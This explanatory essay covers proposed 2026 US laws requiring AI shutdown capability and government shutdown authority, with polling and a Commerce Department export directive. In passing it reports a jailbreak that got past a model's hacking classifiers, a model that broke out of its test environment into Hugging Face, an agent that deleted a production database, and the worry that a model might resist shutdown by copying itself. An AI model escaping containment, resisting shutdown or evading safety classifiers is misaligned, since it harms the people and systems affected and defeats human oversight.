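# Human control over advanced AI: the stewardship argument and laws that let governments order a shutdown

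## The stewardship argument and the shutdown bills of 2026

The stewardship argument is the claim that whoever builds a powerful technology has a duty to make sure humans can still control it. In American politics, it is now used to support bills that would require large AI developers to keep a working way to shut their systems off. Some versions would also let the government order a shutdown. Representative Nathaniel Moran made the argument on 23 July 2026: "Stewardship means making sure humans keep the capability to control the technology we build." He is quoted in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the press release that announced the AI Kill Switch Act.

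Moran, a Texas Republican, became one of three chairs of the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November. The caucus is a cross-party group of more than two dozen House members. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the group plans to help write AI bills and to brief Congress quickly when an AI system malfunctions. Lieu, the bill's lead sponsor, is a Democrat from Los Angeles County who studied computer science. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), he co-chaired the House task force on AI in the previous Congress, and on 18 November House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus, the party's fourth-ranking post in the chamber.

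Moran began the same statement by saying that AI will keep advancing "and it should", so his version of stewardship does not call for halting development. A steward, in the ordinary sense, looks after something on other people's behalf and has to answer for it. Moran's reasoning seems to be that a developer who cannot stop a system cannot answer for it, though he did not say this explicitly.

### Capability, duty and authority

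People in this debate use "kill switch" to mean several different things, and someone can reasonably want one of them and oppose another. The gas supply to a block of flats illustrates the differences. A valve that closes when someone turns it gives the building a way to shut off the gas. A building code may require the owner to fit such a valve and keep it from rusting open. Separately, the law may let a fire officer order the owner to close it. Many owners would fit a valve without a code, and a town could adopt the code without giving the fire officer any new power.

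For AI, the valve corresponds to the *shutdown capability*, the technical means to slow, restrict, suspend or stop a system. The building code corresponds to a *capability duty*, the developer's legal obligation to keep that capability working. The fire officer's power corresponds to *shutdown authority*, a legal power, usually held by a government, to order the developer to use the capability.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) has the duty in one subsection and the authority in the next, so Congress could pass the duty alone. Passing only the authority would make less sense, because a shutdown order may achieve nothing if nobody has maintained the means to carry it out.

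A kill switch is less dramatic than its name. Senator John Kennedy, who has his own bill, described it as "basically an emergency shut-off", as quoted in The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’*. For a large AI service, that means a set of procedures and controls for blocking one account, cutting off all users, or halting the computers that run the model. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that under the Lieu-Moran bill, the company would carry out any order itself, and there would be no button in a government building.

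Moran's line about stewardship mentions only the capability. The case for a legal duty to maintain it also depends on the claim that developers would not reliably do so without a law. The case for shutdown authority depends on the further claim that the government, rather than the company that runs a system, should sometimes decide whether to stop it. Someone could agree with Moran's entire sentence and still reject both claims.

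Supporters of the bill sometimes treat support for a duty on companies to be able to shut down their systems as support for a government power to order a shutdown. The press release cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters, with majorities in both parties, supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. In the same release, Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a campaign group concerned with the risk of human extinction from AI, said that the government must have the power to shut down dangerous systems, and that Americans overwhelmingly support the bill's grant of such powers. They may, but the poll was about what companies must be able to do, so it is weak evidence of how many voters would let the Department of Homeland Security decide on a shutdown.

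The capability to shut down an AI system also does not always exist already. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* reported that Kiteworks, a software company, surveyed 459 security and compliance professionals and found that 79% of their organisations had no tested way to shut down a running AI agent in real time. Kiteworks had forecast 60%. The survey covered organisations in general, many of which only use AI, so its results are weak evidence about the handful of large developers that the Lieu-Moran bill is aimed at.

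### The technical terms

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, so the models that qualify change as better ones are released. Two models named in the press release, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5, were frontier models in the summer of 2026. A law that listed models by name would soon be out of date, which is one reason drafters look for another measure, such as the cost of the computing power that went into a system.

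An *agent* is an AI system that takes actions, such as running code or using websites, as well as answering questions. If asked for a cheap flight to Chicago, a chatbot will list a few, while an agent can also buy the ticket. Lieu said his main reason for legislating now was the move "from AI that answers questions to AI that takes actions", and gave financial transactions, transport and cyber operations as examples.

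*Inference* means running a trained model to produce outputs. When someone types a question into a chatbot, computers in a data centre perform inference to produce the reply. If inference stops, the model can do nothing, but it still exists in storage.

A trained model is stored as *model weights*, the numbers that make it up. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model, just as anyone who has a song file and a player can play the song. The largest models need a great deal of expensive hardware to run, so a copy of their weights alone is of little use to most people.

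The developer of a *closed model* keeps the weights and gives others access through a hosted service, which it can shut off. If a developer publishes the weights, the model is an *open-weight model*, and others can run copies that the developer cannot switch off. A shutdown order to the developer can therefore stop the hosted service but not those copies.

### From the June directive to the lame-duck session

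Lieu and Moran cited two recent events as reasons for their bill. The Commerce Department had used an export law to shut down two Anthropic models with advanced hacking abilities, which the sponsors called an awkward use of that law. OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills had also broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* dates the government's action to 12 June and OpenAI's disclosure to 21 July, about a week after Hugging Face reported the breach.

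The two sponsors introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, on 23 July. Four days later, Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) described concerns that the bill was a knee-jerk reaction to a single incident. But the bill's text has a drafting stamp of 13 July, before the breach became public, so the breach can hardly have prompted the drafting. It may well have hurried the introduction, and it certainly helped publicize the bill.

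In the same month, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced an overlapping bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). It is mainly about audits and risk assessments of AI developers, but it would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

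Political attention peaked in September. A researcher resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that AI could kill everyone within a decade, and on 12 September the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development. President Trump responded two days later by calling the idea of AI taking over and destroying the world a "hoax", and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress could not rush AI legislation. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler had meanwhile announced the Stop Rogue AI Act. *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), a release from Gottheimer's office dated 9 September, presents the bill as a way for businesses and federal agencies to find and stop agents inside their own networks. ITPro, however, dates the formal introduction to 15 September.

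On 16 September Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to pass his AI Emergency Button Act in the Senate by unanimous consent. That procedure avoids a long debate and a recorded vote, but a single senator can block it. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, did so. The Turkish broadcaster A News reported that Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI, and that Kennedy rejected the idea, saying it would cause further delay. Paul told reporters the next day that it would be "crazy" to regulate an entire industry from the Senate floor in one day.

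One senator's objection is poor evidence of how the other ninety-nine would have voted. Kennedy's reading of his own party is better evidence, and he said there was "no appetite in my caucus" for doing anything (Fox News, *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI 'kill switch'*, 2026). *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on the eve of the attempt that other senators expected none of the pending AI bills to move.

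On 24 September, Representative Tom Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican, introduced a House bill with the same name as Kennedy's. According to his announcement, distributed by Targeted News Service, the bill would require AI developers to install an emergency kill switch. He gave a reason close to Moran's, that humans must "remain in control" of complex AI systems.

H.R. 9917 had gathered eleven cosponsors by 5 October, according to the legislative tracker PolicyRisk. Two of them, Moran and Anna Paulina Luna of Florida, are Republicans, and all eight who signed in October are Democrats. The bill's support was therefore bipartisan but already heavily Democratic before the election.

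In the midterms of 3 November, Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House, against 173 for the Republicans, and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. On 9 November Lieu told Bloomberg Government that his bill was "a common sense idea" which Congress could pass in the lame-duck session, the weeks between an election and the start of the next Congress. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

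| Bill | Lead sponsors | What it would do | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Capability duty on large developers; Homeland Security could order a shutdown | In the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November |
| AI Emergency Button Act (Senate) | Kennedy (R) | Capability duty; companies would decide when to use the switch | Paul blocked fast passage on 16 September |
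| AI Emergency Button Act (House) | Kean (R) | Capability duty | Kean introduced it on 24 September |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Audits; Commerce could suspend or restrict development | Trahan was rewriting it in November |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Gottheimer (D), Lawler (R) | Federal standards for finding and controlling agents | Sponsors introduced it in September |

Trahan may go ahead with her rewrite without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes when Lau and colleagues wrote on 1 December. Three days later, the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) listed a kill-switch requirement among the ideas being discussed but found no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into a final law.

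Democratic control of Congress from January improves the odds that a shutdown bill will get a hearing and a vote. But the party's fifty-six senators are four short of the sixty votes most bills need to overcome a filibuster, and neither chamber's majority is large enough to override a veto. A shutdown law would still need some Republican votes and, in all likelihood, the signature of a president who has resisted anything that might hinder the industry. Moran's support as a Republican may therefore matter more in the next Congress than it did in this one.

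### Supporters and opponents

Five advocacy groups and no AI developers endorsed the Lieu-Moran bill in the sponsors' press release. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argued that developers who can monitor and stop their agents will win customers that their competitors cannot. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said that current law does not guarantee that a company can shut down its most powerful systems. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said that no advanced model should go into use without a reliable off switch. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute said that both the technical means and the legal authority to shut systems down are necessary for national security. Leahy of ControlAI welcomed the bill as a step and said that addressing the danger from superintelligent AI will take further work.

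Adam Thierer, an opponent at the R Street Institute think tank, told Reason that a government-mandated kill switch was not necessarily the right answer to the Hugging Face breach, and that officials were more likely to misuse the power than to solve an emergency with it. Paul objected to the mandate's breadth, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses drug prescriptions.

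Some doubts come from people who are not campaigning against the bills. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI now runs on phones, laptops and networks everywhere, and that anyone shutting it down would first have to find all of it. Gary Barlet of Illumio, another security company, worried about businesses whose work would stop overnight if the model were shut down. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* raised the possibility that a capable model would resist a shutdown, for instance by copying itself elsewhere.

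Most of this criticism falls under three objections: that a government would abuse or overuse the power, that the law would burden developers and slow innovation, and that a shutdown would fail in the emergency Congress designed it for. The first applies mainly to the government's authority to order a shutdown, so a bill that leaves the switch with companies avoids much of it. Kennedy's bill does this, but Paul still objected to it.

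## Testing the argument: does human control require a shutdown law?

Moran put the stewardship argument in one sentence, and getting from that sentence to a shutdown law takes several steps that he left out. Written in full, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. People who build a powerful technology must answer for what it does.
2. They cannot answer for it unless they are able to stop it.
3. AI developers will not reliably keep that ability unless a law makes them.
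4. So the law should require developers to keep it.
5. The government should also be able to order developers to use it.

Hardly anyone in this debate disputes the moral claim that builders must answer for what they build. Whether answering for something requires being able to stop it is partly a moral question and partly a question about what "answering for" means. Step 3 is an empirical claim about how developers behave without a law, so evidence could show that it is false. The duty in step 4 also depends on whether the requirement's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, because companies neglect many things that do not justify a law.

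The government power in step 5 does not follow from the other four steps, so it needs a defence of its own.

### How well the steps hold up

The claim that nobody can answer for what they cannot stop is not obviously true. A drug company cannot stop a pill that a patient has already swallowed, but it still answers for the pill by testing it beforehand and paying compensation if it does harm. The claim is more convincing for a technology that keeps acting after its release and could do more harm than any company could pay for. A frontier agent may fit that description, but software that analyses drug prescriptions, which Rand Paul worried about, mostly does not. A drafter who relies on this claim therefore has a reason to keep the law narrow.

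Lieu (2026) argued in *AI is already too powerful*, an op-ed published three weeks after he introduced the bill, that agents are especially likely to need stopping. He gave the example of sending his son to buy a gallon of milk with $4. If the price had gone up to $5, the boy would come home without milk, but an agent fixed on its goal lacks the common sense that stops him from robbing a bank for the difference. Lieu also cited real cases, including an agent that deleted a software company's entire production database in April and the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face, which by his account was only trying to finish its test.

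These cases are good evidence that agents can do unintended damage, but weaker evidence that developers neglect the means to stop them. In the Hugging Face breach, the test environment failed to contain the model, but Lieu does not claim that OpenAI tried and failed to shut the model down. The June directive is, if anything, evidence against such neglect. Anthropic's two most powerful models went offline after the Commerce Department acted, so the company evidently had the ability to shut them down, although no shutdown law required it to.

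Mark Beall's claim that a working switch wins customers also counts against step 3, because it would give developers a commercial reason to keep one. But customers will mostly pay for a switch that protects them, and the bill addresses catastrophes that would mostly hurt others. Without a law, developers would plausibly neglect the switch, though Lieu's cases do not show this.

Lieu defends the bill with two sets of comparisons that support different parts of it. He points out that factories, subways and jet skis have kill switches. Operators use these to stop their own machines, so the comparison supports requiring companies to be able to shut down their AI systems. He also mentions federal agencies that order contaminated food off the shelves and recall defective cars. Only these orders resemble a government power to order a shutdown, because an official overrules the company.

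The usual reasons for recalls may also apply to AI. A company loses money by withdrawing a product, so it may wait too long, and an agency may know about dangers that the company has missed. But the developer probably understands its system better than any official does, and an official could misuse the power to order a shutdown. Supporters of shutdown authority have to show that the reasons for it outweigh these objections.

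### Where the idea of stewardship comes from

In Christian thought, humans look after a creation that belongs to God and will have to account for how they used it. Clara Piano, an economist at the University of Mississippi, applies this idea to technology in The Believe Journal's *Faithful Stewardship in a Time of Rapid Technological Progress*. She regards each new technology as a tool that began as a human idea, and thinks people are responsible for working out how to use it prudently. She welcomes technological development as a sign of hope, but she also worries that technology has made it easier for totalitarian states to watch and oppress their people. A reader who shares that worry could agree with Moran's sentence and still be wary of letting a government shut AI systems down.

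In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British technology policy scholar David Collingridge described the problem that a shutdown capability is supposed to solve. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Writers on technology now call this the Collingridge dilemma. A hospital that starts using an AI system to schedule operations could easily drop it in the first week. Five years later, when the people who used to do the scheduling have left, dropping it might mean cancelling operations.

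Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions they can easily correct. A capability duty partly follows that advice, because developers would build early on a way to stop a system, and nobody would have to predict what it will do wrong. But the duty does nothing to reduce dependence. Even if the switch on the hospital's system works perfectly in its fifth year, using it would still mean cancelling operations.

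American officials took up the word "stewardship" for new technologies in 2010, after the J. Craig Venter Institute announced a self-replicating bacterial cell with a synthetic genome. President Barack Obama asked the Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues to review synthetic biology, the engineering of organisms with new functions. Its report, *New Directions* (2010), made "responsible stewardship" one of five principles for judging emerging technologies. The commission described stewardship as a shared obligation to show concern for people who cannot represent themselves, such as children and future generations, and for the environment they will live in. It also said that a responsible process for these technologies would include "mechanisms for limiting their use when necessary".

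That phrase comes close to a shutdown capability, but the commission found no reason for new federal regulation or a moratorium. It thought synthetic biology posed limited risks at the time, and it endorsed "regulatory parsimony", meaning only as much oversight as justice, fairness, security and safety require. The commission's chair wrote the next year in a journal article, *The Ethics of Synthetic Biology* (Gutmann, 2011), that stewardship rules out both pursuing progress without limits and blocking it until all the risks are known.

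Some campaigners thought the commission had been too relaxed. Darnovsky (2010), whose organisation signed a letter from 58 public interest organisations in 22 countries, reports in *Bioethics Commission on Synthetic Biology* that the letter called the commission's recommendations "deeply flawed". Whoever was right, the commission's position is a problem for anyone who thinks that stewardship leads directly to legislation, because it accepted a duty of stewardship and the need for ways to limit a technology's use without asking for a law. Supporters of an AI law have to argue that AI is more dangerous than synthetic biology, or that its developers are less careful.

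In *Developing a framework for responsible innovation* (2013), Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten gave stewardship a more collective meaning. They described responsible innovation as a way of caring for the future in which society as a whole acts as steward of science and technology. In their framework, innovators should anticipate effects, examine their own assumptions, include the public, and change course when they learn something new. Stopping a system is one way to change course. The call to include the public also gives some support to the idea that a company should not decide alone, but it does not show that the Department of Homeland Security should share in the decision.

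Moran's wording probably comes most directly from the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The OECD is a group of mostly rich countries, including the United States, and its recommendation was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Its first section sets out "principles for responsible stewardship of trustworthy AI". The principle that mentions stewardship links it to beneficial results, such as greater creativity, less inequality and protection of the environment.

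In 2024 the OECD's member countries added to their recommendation on AI that mechanisms should be in place, "as appropriate", so that people can safely override, repair or decommission an AI system that risks causing undue harm. The OECD addresses this to everyone who plays an active part in an AI system's life, including its developer and the organisations that use it. The recommendation is not legally binding. It supports the idea that AI systems should be stoppable, but leaves each country to decide whether to legislate.

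### Control as an option

An economist might call a shutdown capability an option, because it gives its owner a choice that can be valuable even if they never use it. A small example with invented numbers shows how much that choice could be worth.

Suppose that running an AI system is worth +10 to society if the system behaves well, which has a probability of 0.9. If the system turns out to be dangerous, which has a probability of 0.1, running it is worth −200. Not running it is worth 0. The expected value is the average result, with each outcome counted in proportion to its probability.

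| Situation | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| No switch | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 | −11 |
| Perfect switch | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 0 | +9 |
| Switch that works 80% of the time | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 200 | +5 |
| The same switch, which someone also wrongly uses in 10% of good cases | 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 200 | +4.1 |

Even an imperfect switch makes it worthwhile to run a system that it would otherwise be sensible not to run. This gives some support to the claim that control helps AI to advance. Lieu makes the same point when he writes that brakes let cars go fast.

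If *r* is the probability that the switch works when people need it, and nobody uses it wrongly, the expected value is 9 − 20 × (1 − *r*), or 20*r* − 11. This is above zero only if *r* is more than 0.55, so the system is worth running only if the switch works more than 55% of the times people need it.

For a shutdown to work, someone has to notice the danger, decide to act, and carry out the shutdown before the harm happens. If people notice in time in 90% of cases, decide in time in 90% of those, and the machinery then works 99% of the time, the shutdown succeeds in about 80% of cases. In this example, a law that dealt only with the machinery would improve the most reliable step.

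The result also depends heavily on how dangerous the system is. If the probability of disaster is 0.01 instead of 0.1, the system has an expected value of +7.9 with no switch. Adding the switch that works 80% of the time lowers this to about +7.5 if someone wrongly uses it in 20% of good cases, so society would be slightly better off without it. This is a reason to aim a shutdown law at the most dangerous systems and to make wrongful use rare.

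In the same example, a developer might neglect the switch because it would not bear the full loss. Suppose it receives the whole +10 when things go well, but bears only 20 of the 200 when they go badly, because it would go bankrupt before paying the rest. Without a switch, the developer's expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20, or +7, so it would run a system from which society expects to lose 11. A perfect switch would raise the developer's expected value to +9, but if the switch cost 3 to maintain, the developer would be better off without it. Society would still gain from the switch, going from −11 to +6 after paying for it.

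This gap is also the best reason for letting someone outside the company order a shutdown. Suppose the company already has a perfect switch and receives an ambiguous warning that leaves a 10% chance of disaster if the system keeps running. If it must decide now, with no chance to stop later, the company still expects to gain 7 by carrying on, while society expects to lose 11. Requiring the company to keep the switch working would not close that gap. Making it liable for damage would help, but only up to the amount it could pay.

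But officials also have distorted incentives. The public would blame them for a disaster they failed to prevent, and would probably never hear about the benefits lost to a needless shutdown. So an official may stop systems too readily. The example does not show whether this is worse than a company stopping them too late, because that depends on numbers nobody knows.

### Objections to the argument

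"Human control" can mean control by very few people. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, considered it "dangerously unclear" who would order a shutdown and when that would be justified. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, warned that society would lose useful insights if it allowed only some twenty organisations to evaluate models, and said that ordinary people should be able to report problems (Simon, 2026, *Who's in charge here?*). He was discussing the testing of AI systems, but the same reasoning suggests that a shutdown law should let people outside the company and the government raise an alarm.

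This objection to the slogan is fair, but it is less damaging to the bill, because a few people already control these systems. Senator Bernie Sanders, quoted in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, said that "a handful of the richest people in the world" had made virtually all the decisions about AI's development. Shutdown authority would add a second party that can stop a system. It would not by itself give officials the much larger power to run the system or choose what it does. Officials could still abuse shutdown authority, for instance by threatening a company they dislike, so the law needs limits on its use.

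Another objection is that a good steward should develop a beneficial technology, so holding it back could be a failure of stewardship. The OECD's text partly supports this reading because it links stewardship to benefits for people and the planet. In a survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 35.6% of Americans agreed that, given the potential benefits, it would be irresponsible not to create AI.

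Moran would presumably agree too, since he said that AI should keep advancing. The objection is weak against a duty to keep a switch that nobody uses, except for what the switch costs. It is stronger against the authority to order a shutdown, because people lose the benefits of a medical or scientific system for as long as officials wrongly keep it off. A supporter of the law can accept this and argue for short shutdowns and quick reviews.

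Some people reject the idea that humans should have dominion over AI systems. Gutmann wrote that humans are uniquely placed among living beings to be stewards of nature, and Lieu wrote that humans, "not the machines", must remain in control. Both take it for granted that humans are in charge. If a future AI system had experiences and interests, switching it off might wrong the system, even though humans had built it.

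Researchers have not settled whether any AI system has interests, but the stewardship argument probably holds either way. Societies restrain people who pose a serious danger to others, even though those people have interests. Stopping a model's inference also leaves its weights in storage, so the developer can restart it. The objection that AI systems may have interests would matter more if a law required developers to delete a model or allowed a shutdown for trivial reasons.

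The ban on superintelligence that Sanders proposed in September is a more serious rival, because it starts from much the same moral claims as Moran's argument. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, argue that nobody should build a system that can't be controlled. Their Artificial Superintelligence Ban Act would prohibit AI systems that surpass human intelligence, could overthrow human governments, or have dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and a review process in place. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years.

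The two bills overlap, because a capability duty, taken literally, also bans developers from running any system they cannot shut down. They differ mainly in timing, since a capability duty lets a company build first and requires it to keep control afterwards. Sanders and Casar would stop the company from building at all, because they do not expect it to keep control of something more intelligent than its staff.

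How convincing this is depends on how bad someone expects the worst case to be. If the bad outcome in the invented example is −20,000 instead of −200, the switch must work more than 99.55% of the time before the system is worth running. Someone who fears human extinction would make the loss larger still and may reasonably conclude that no switch could be good enough, while someone who thinks the worst realistic case is a very damaging cyberattack can accept a much less reliable one. It is also consistent to support both laws, and ControlAI, which welcomed the Lieu-Moran bill as a step, comes close to doing so.

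The stewardship argument supports a shutdown law only where shutdown is possible. A company did switch off the hosted models that went offline in June, so the claim that nobody can control AI is overstated for models like those and doesn't justify banning them. If a future system can hide its plans or resist being stopped, Moran's own premises may support a ban more naturally than a shutdown law.

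### What the polls can show

In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), 86% of those who answered agreed that "there should be a guaranteed 'off switch' for the most powerful AI systems", 6% disagreed and 9% were not sure. The sponsors present the 86% as support for requiring a shutdown capability, but the question did not mention a law, a company's duty or a government order.

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June, just before the Commerce Department's directive and about six weeks before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. It gives a margin of error of 4.2 percentage points, but the respondents came from online panels that people choose to join, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. TIME has described the institute as a nonprofit that advocates more caution about AI, so it is not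 a neutral sponsor.

People tend to agree with a statement when they aren't given a reason to disagree, and the off-switch question didn't include one. A question about government safety testing in the same poll included a warning about too much government influence over private companies, and support for testing was 59%. If the off-switch question had mentioned possible abuse, support would probably have been below 86%, though it might still have been a clear majority.

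The question format made an even bigger difference to support for a ban. In the same poll, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control, a position that resembles Sanders and Casar's. But when respondents had to choose between a temporary ban on more powerful systems and mandatory safety measures, only 21% chose the ban and 66% the safety measures. The forced choice is the better guide to what voters would do if both bills were on offer, because respondents had to weigh one against the other.

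The polling company Verasight came closer to asking about shutdown authority when it surveyed 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June for its own report, *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026). In that survey, 80% supported giving the federal government authority to block the release of an AI system found to pose a risk. Asked who should generally have the final say when the government and a company disagree about safety, 49% chose the government, 16% chose the companies and 35% were unsure. Blocking a release is easier to accept than shutting down a service that people already rely on, so support for the power in the Lieu-Moran bill may be lower than 80%. Still, these answers are better evidence about shutdown authority than the 86% figure.

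Politico commissioned a poll during the argument over Amodei's call for slower development. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), the research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online from 13 to 15 September. Of these, 17% thought AI was almost certain to destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, which add up to the 63% in the headlines. In the same poll, 48% favoured a pause in AI development and 31% favoured continuing. Support for a pause was higher on the left (58%) than on the right (44%), based on how people voted in the 2024 presidential election.

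Accounts of that second question differ slightly. The Blaze described the alternative as development continuing "unabated", while Common Dreams quoted Politico's summary, which referred to pausing "more advanced AI models" and to "continued development". Small differences in wording like these can shift poll results by several points. Neither account mentions a question about kill switches, so the poll is evidence of worry about AI and support for a pause, but not of support for a shutdown law.

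Even the level of worry depends on the question. An ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll found that 33% of Americans see a high risk of human extinction from AI, as reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Politico's 63% includes people who saw only a moderate risk. Without them, the figure falls to 37%, close to the other poll's result.

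Worry does not necessarily change votes, either. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June, 27% said that AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). The summer's incidents may have changed that. In an Associated Press and NORC poll shortly before the midterms, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Boston 25 News, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). But people can call many issues very important without basing their vote on any of them.

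Focus groups suggest why a kill switch is popular with people who dislike regulation. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of sessions in July and August, in which the firm tested arguments for AI safety measures on conservative and liberal men and women. Conservatives were grudgingly willing to accept regulation, but they preferred specific measures to more regulation in general because they distrusted bureaucracy. One of the measures would require companies to have a kill switch for a crisis. Participants in the first round supported the proposed measures whether or not they feared a catastrophe.

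One liberal participant in the Engagious focus groups asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" Focus groups are small, and Engagious was looking for messages that work, so its findings are weak evidence of how many Americans hold these views. They do fit the larger polls, where people support an off switch more readily than they trust whoever might control it.

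## Checking what governments and companies can already stop

A shutdown law is worthwhile only if it adds to what governments and companies can already do. In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic one letter, and two frontier models went offline worldwide the same evening. Lieu uses this case to argue that the government needs a proper shutdown authority, though a sceptic could reply that the case shows it already has one.

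### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable had strong protections against misuse for hacking and was open to the general public. Mythos had fewer protections and went only to a small group of partners, who used it to defend computer systems.

Much of Fable's protection came from classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each conversation and block requests that look like attempts to get help with a cyberattack. Researchers at Amazon found a *jailbreak*, a way of wording requests that got around these safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

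The government learned of Amazon's report, and Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. From then on, the company needed an export licence to give any foreign national access to either model. The rule also covered foreigners inside the United States, including some of Anthropic's own staff, Fortune (2026) reported.

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence. The letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), officials had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

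Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a 2018 statute that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that applies when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a foreign military-intelligence service. Neither ground has much to do with jailbreaks. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter contained no details of the security concern, and officials had presented their evidence only verbally.

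The letter did not order a shutdown, and Americans could lawfully have kept using both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. Willison (2026) published a log from a script that had been sending Fable the word "hi" about once a minute that evening. Fable last answered just before 9:58 p.m. Eastern time, and a minute later the script got an error message recommending an older model, Opus 4.8. For that user at least, the shutdown came about four and a half hours after the letter.

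Anthropic described Fable as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", though it had been out for only three days. The company's other models stayed online. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) pointed out that businesses with Fable built into their own software risked an interruption even if all their staff were American.

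On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos again. The permission also covered foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. Fable stayed off until Commerce withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and users got it back on 1 July. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) called the dispute an 18-day standoff.

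By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its own account, blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models, quick reports of serious jailbreaks and computing power for testing. DW reported that Lutnick, in a letter seen by Reuters, said he had lifted the restrictions after the company agreed, among other things, to proactively look for and deal with security risks.

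The two sides still disagree about whether the models needed to go offline. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw Fable, and that the company refused. He said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that every other model it tested, including the older Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. It also said researchers at Commerce's AI testing centre had found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

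Anthropic had a lot to lose from the order, so its account needs outside support. Some comes from more than 80 security executives and experts who signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026). If the signers were right, the public lost a useful model for more than two weeks and gained little. Supporters of shutdown authority worry that a company will decline to withdraw a dangerous product when the government asks, which is what happened if Sacks was right.

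### Whether the Commerce Department had the power

Export law normally covers sending things abroad or giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States. A foreigner who uses Fable receives its answers, but the model itself stays on a server. A skilled user who collected enough answers might still be able to work out how to reproduce the model.

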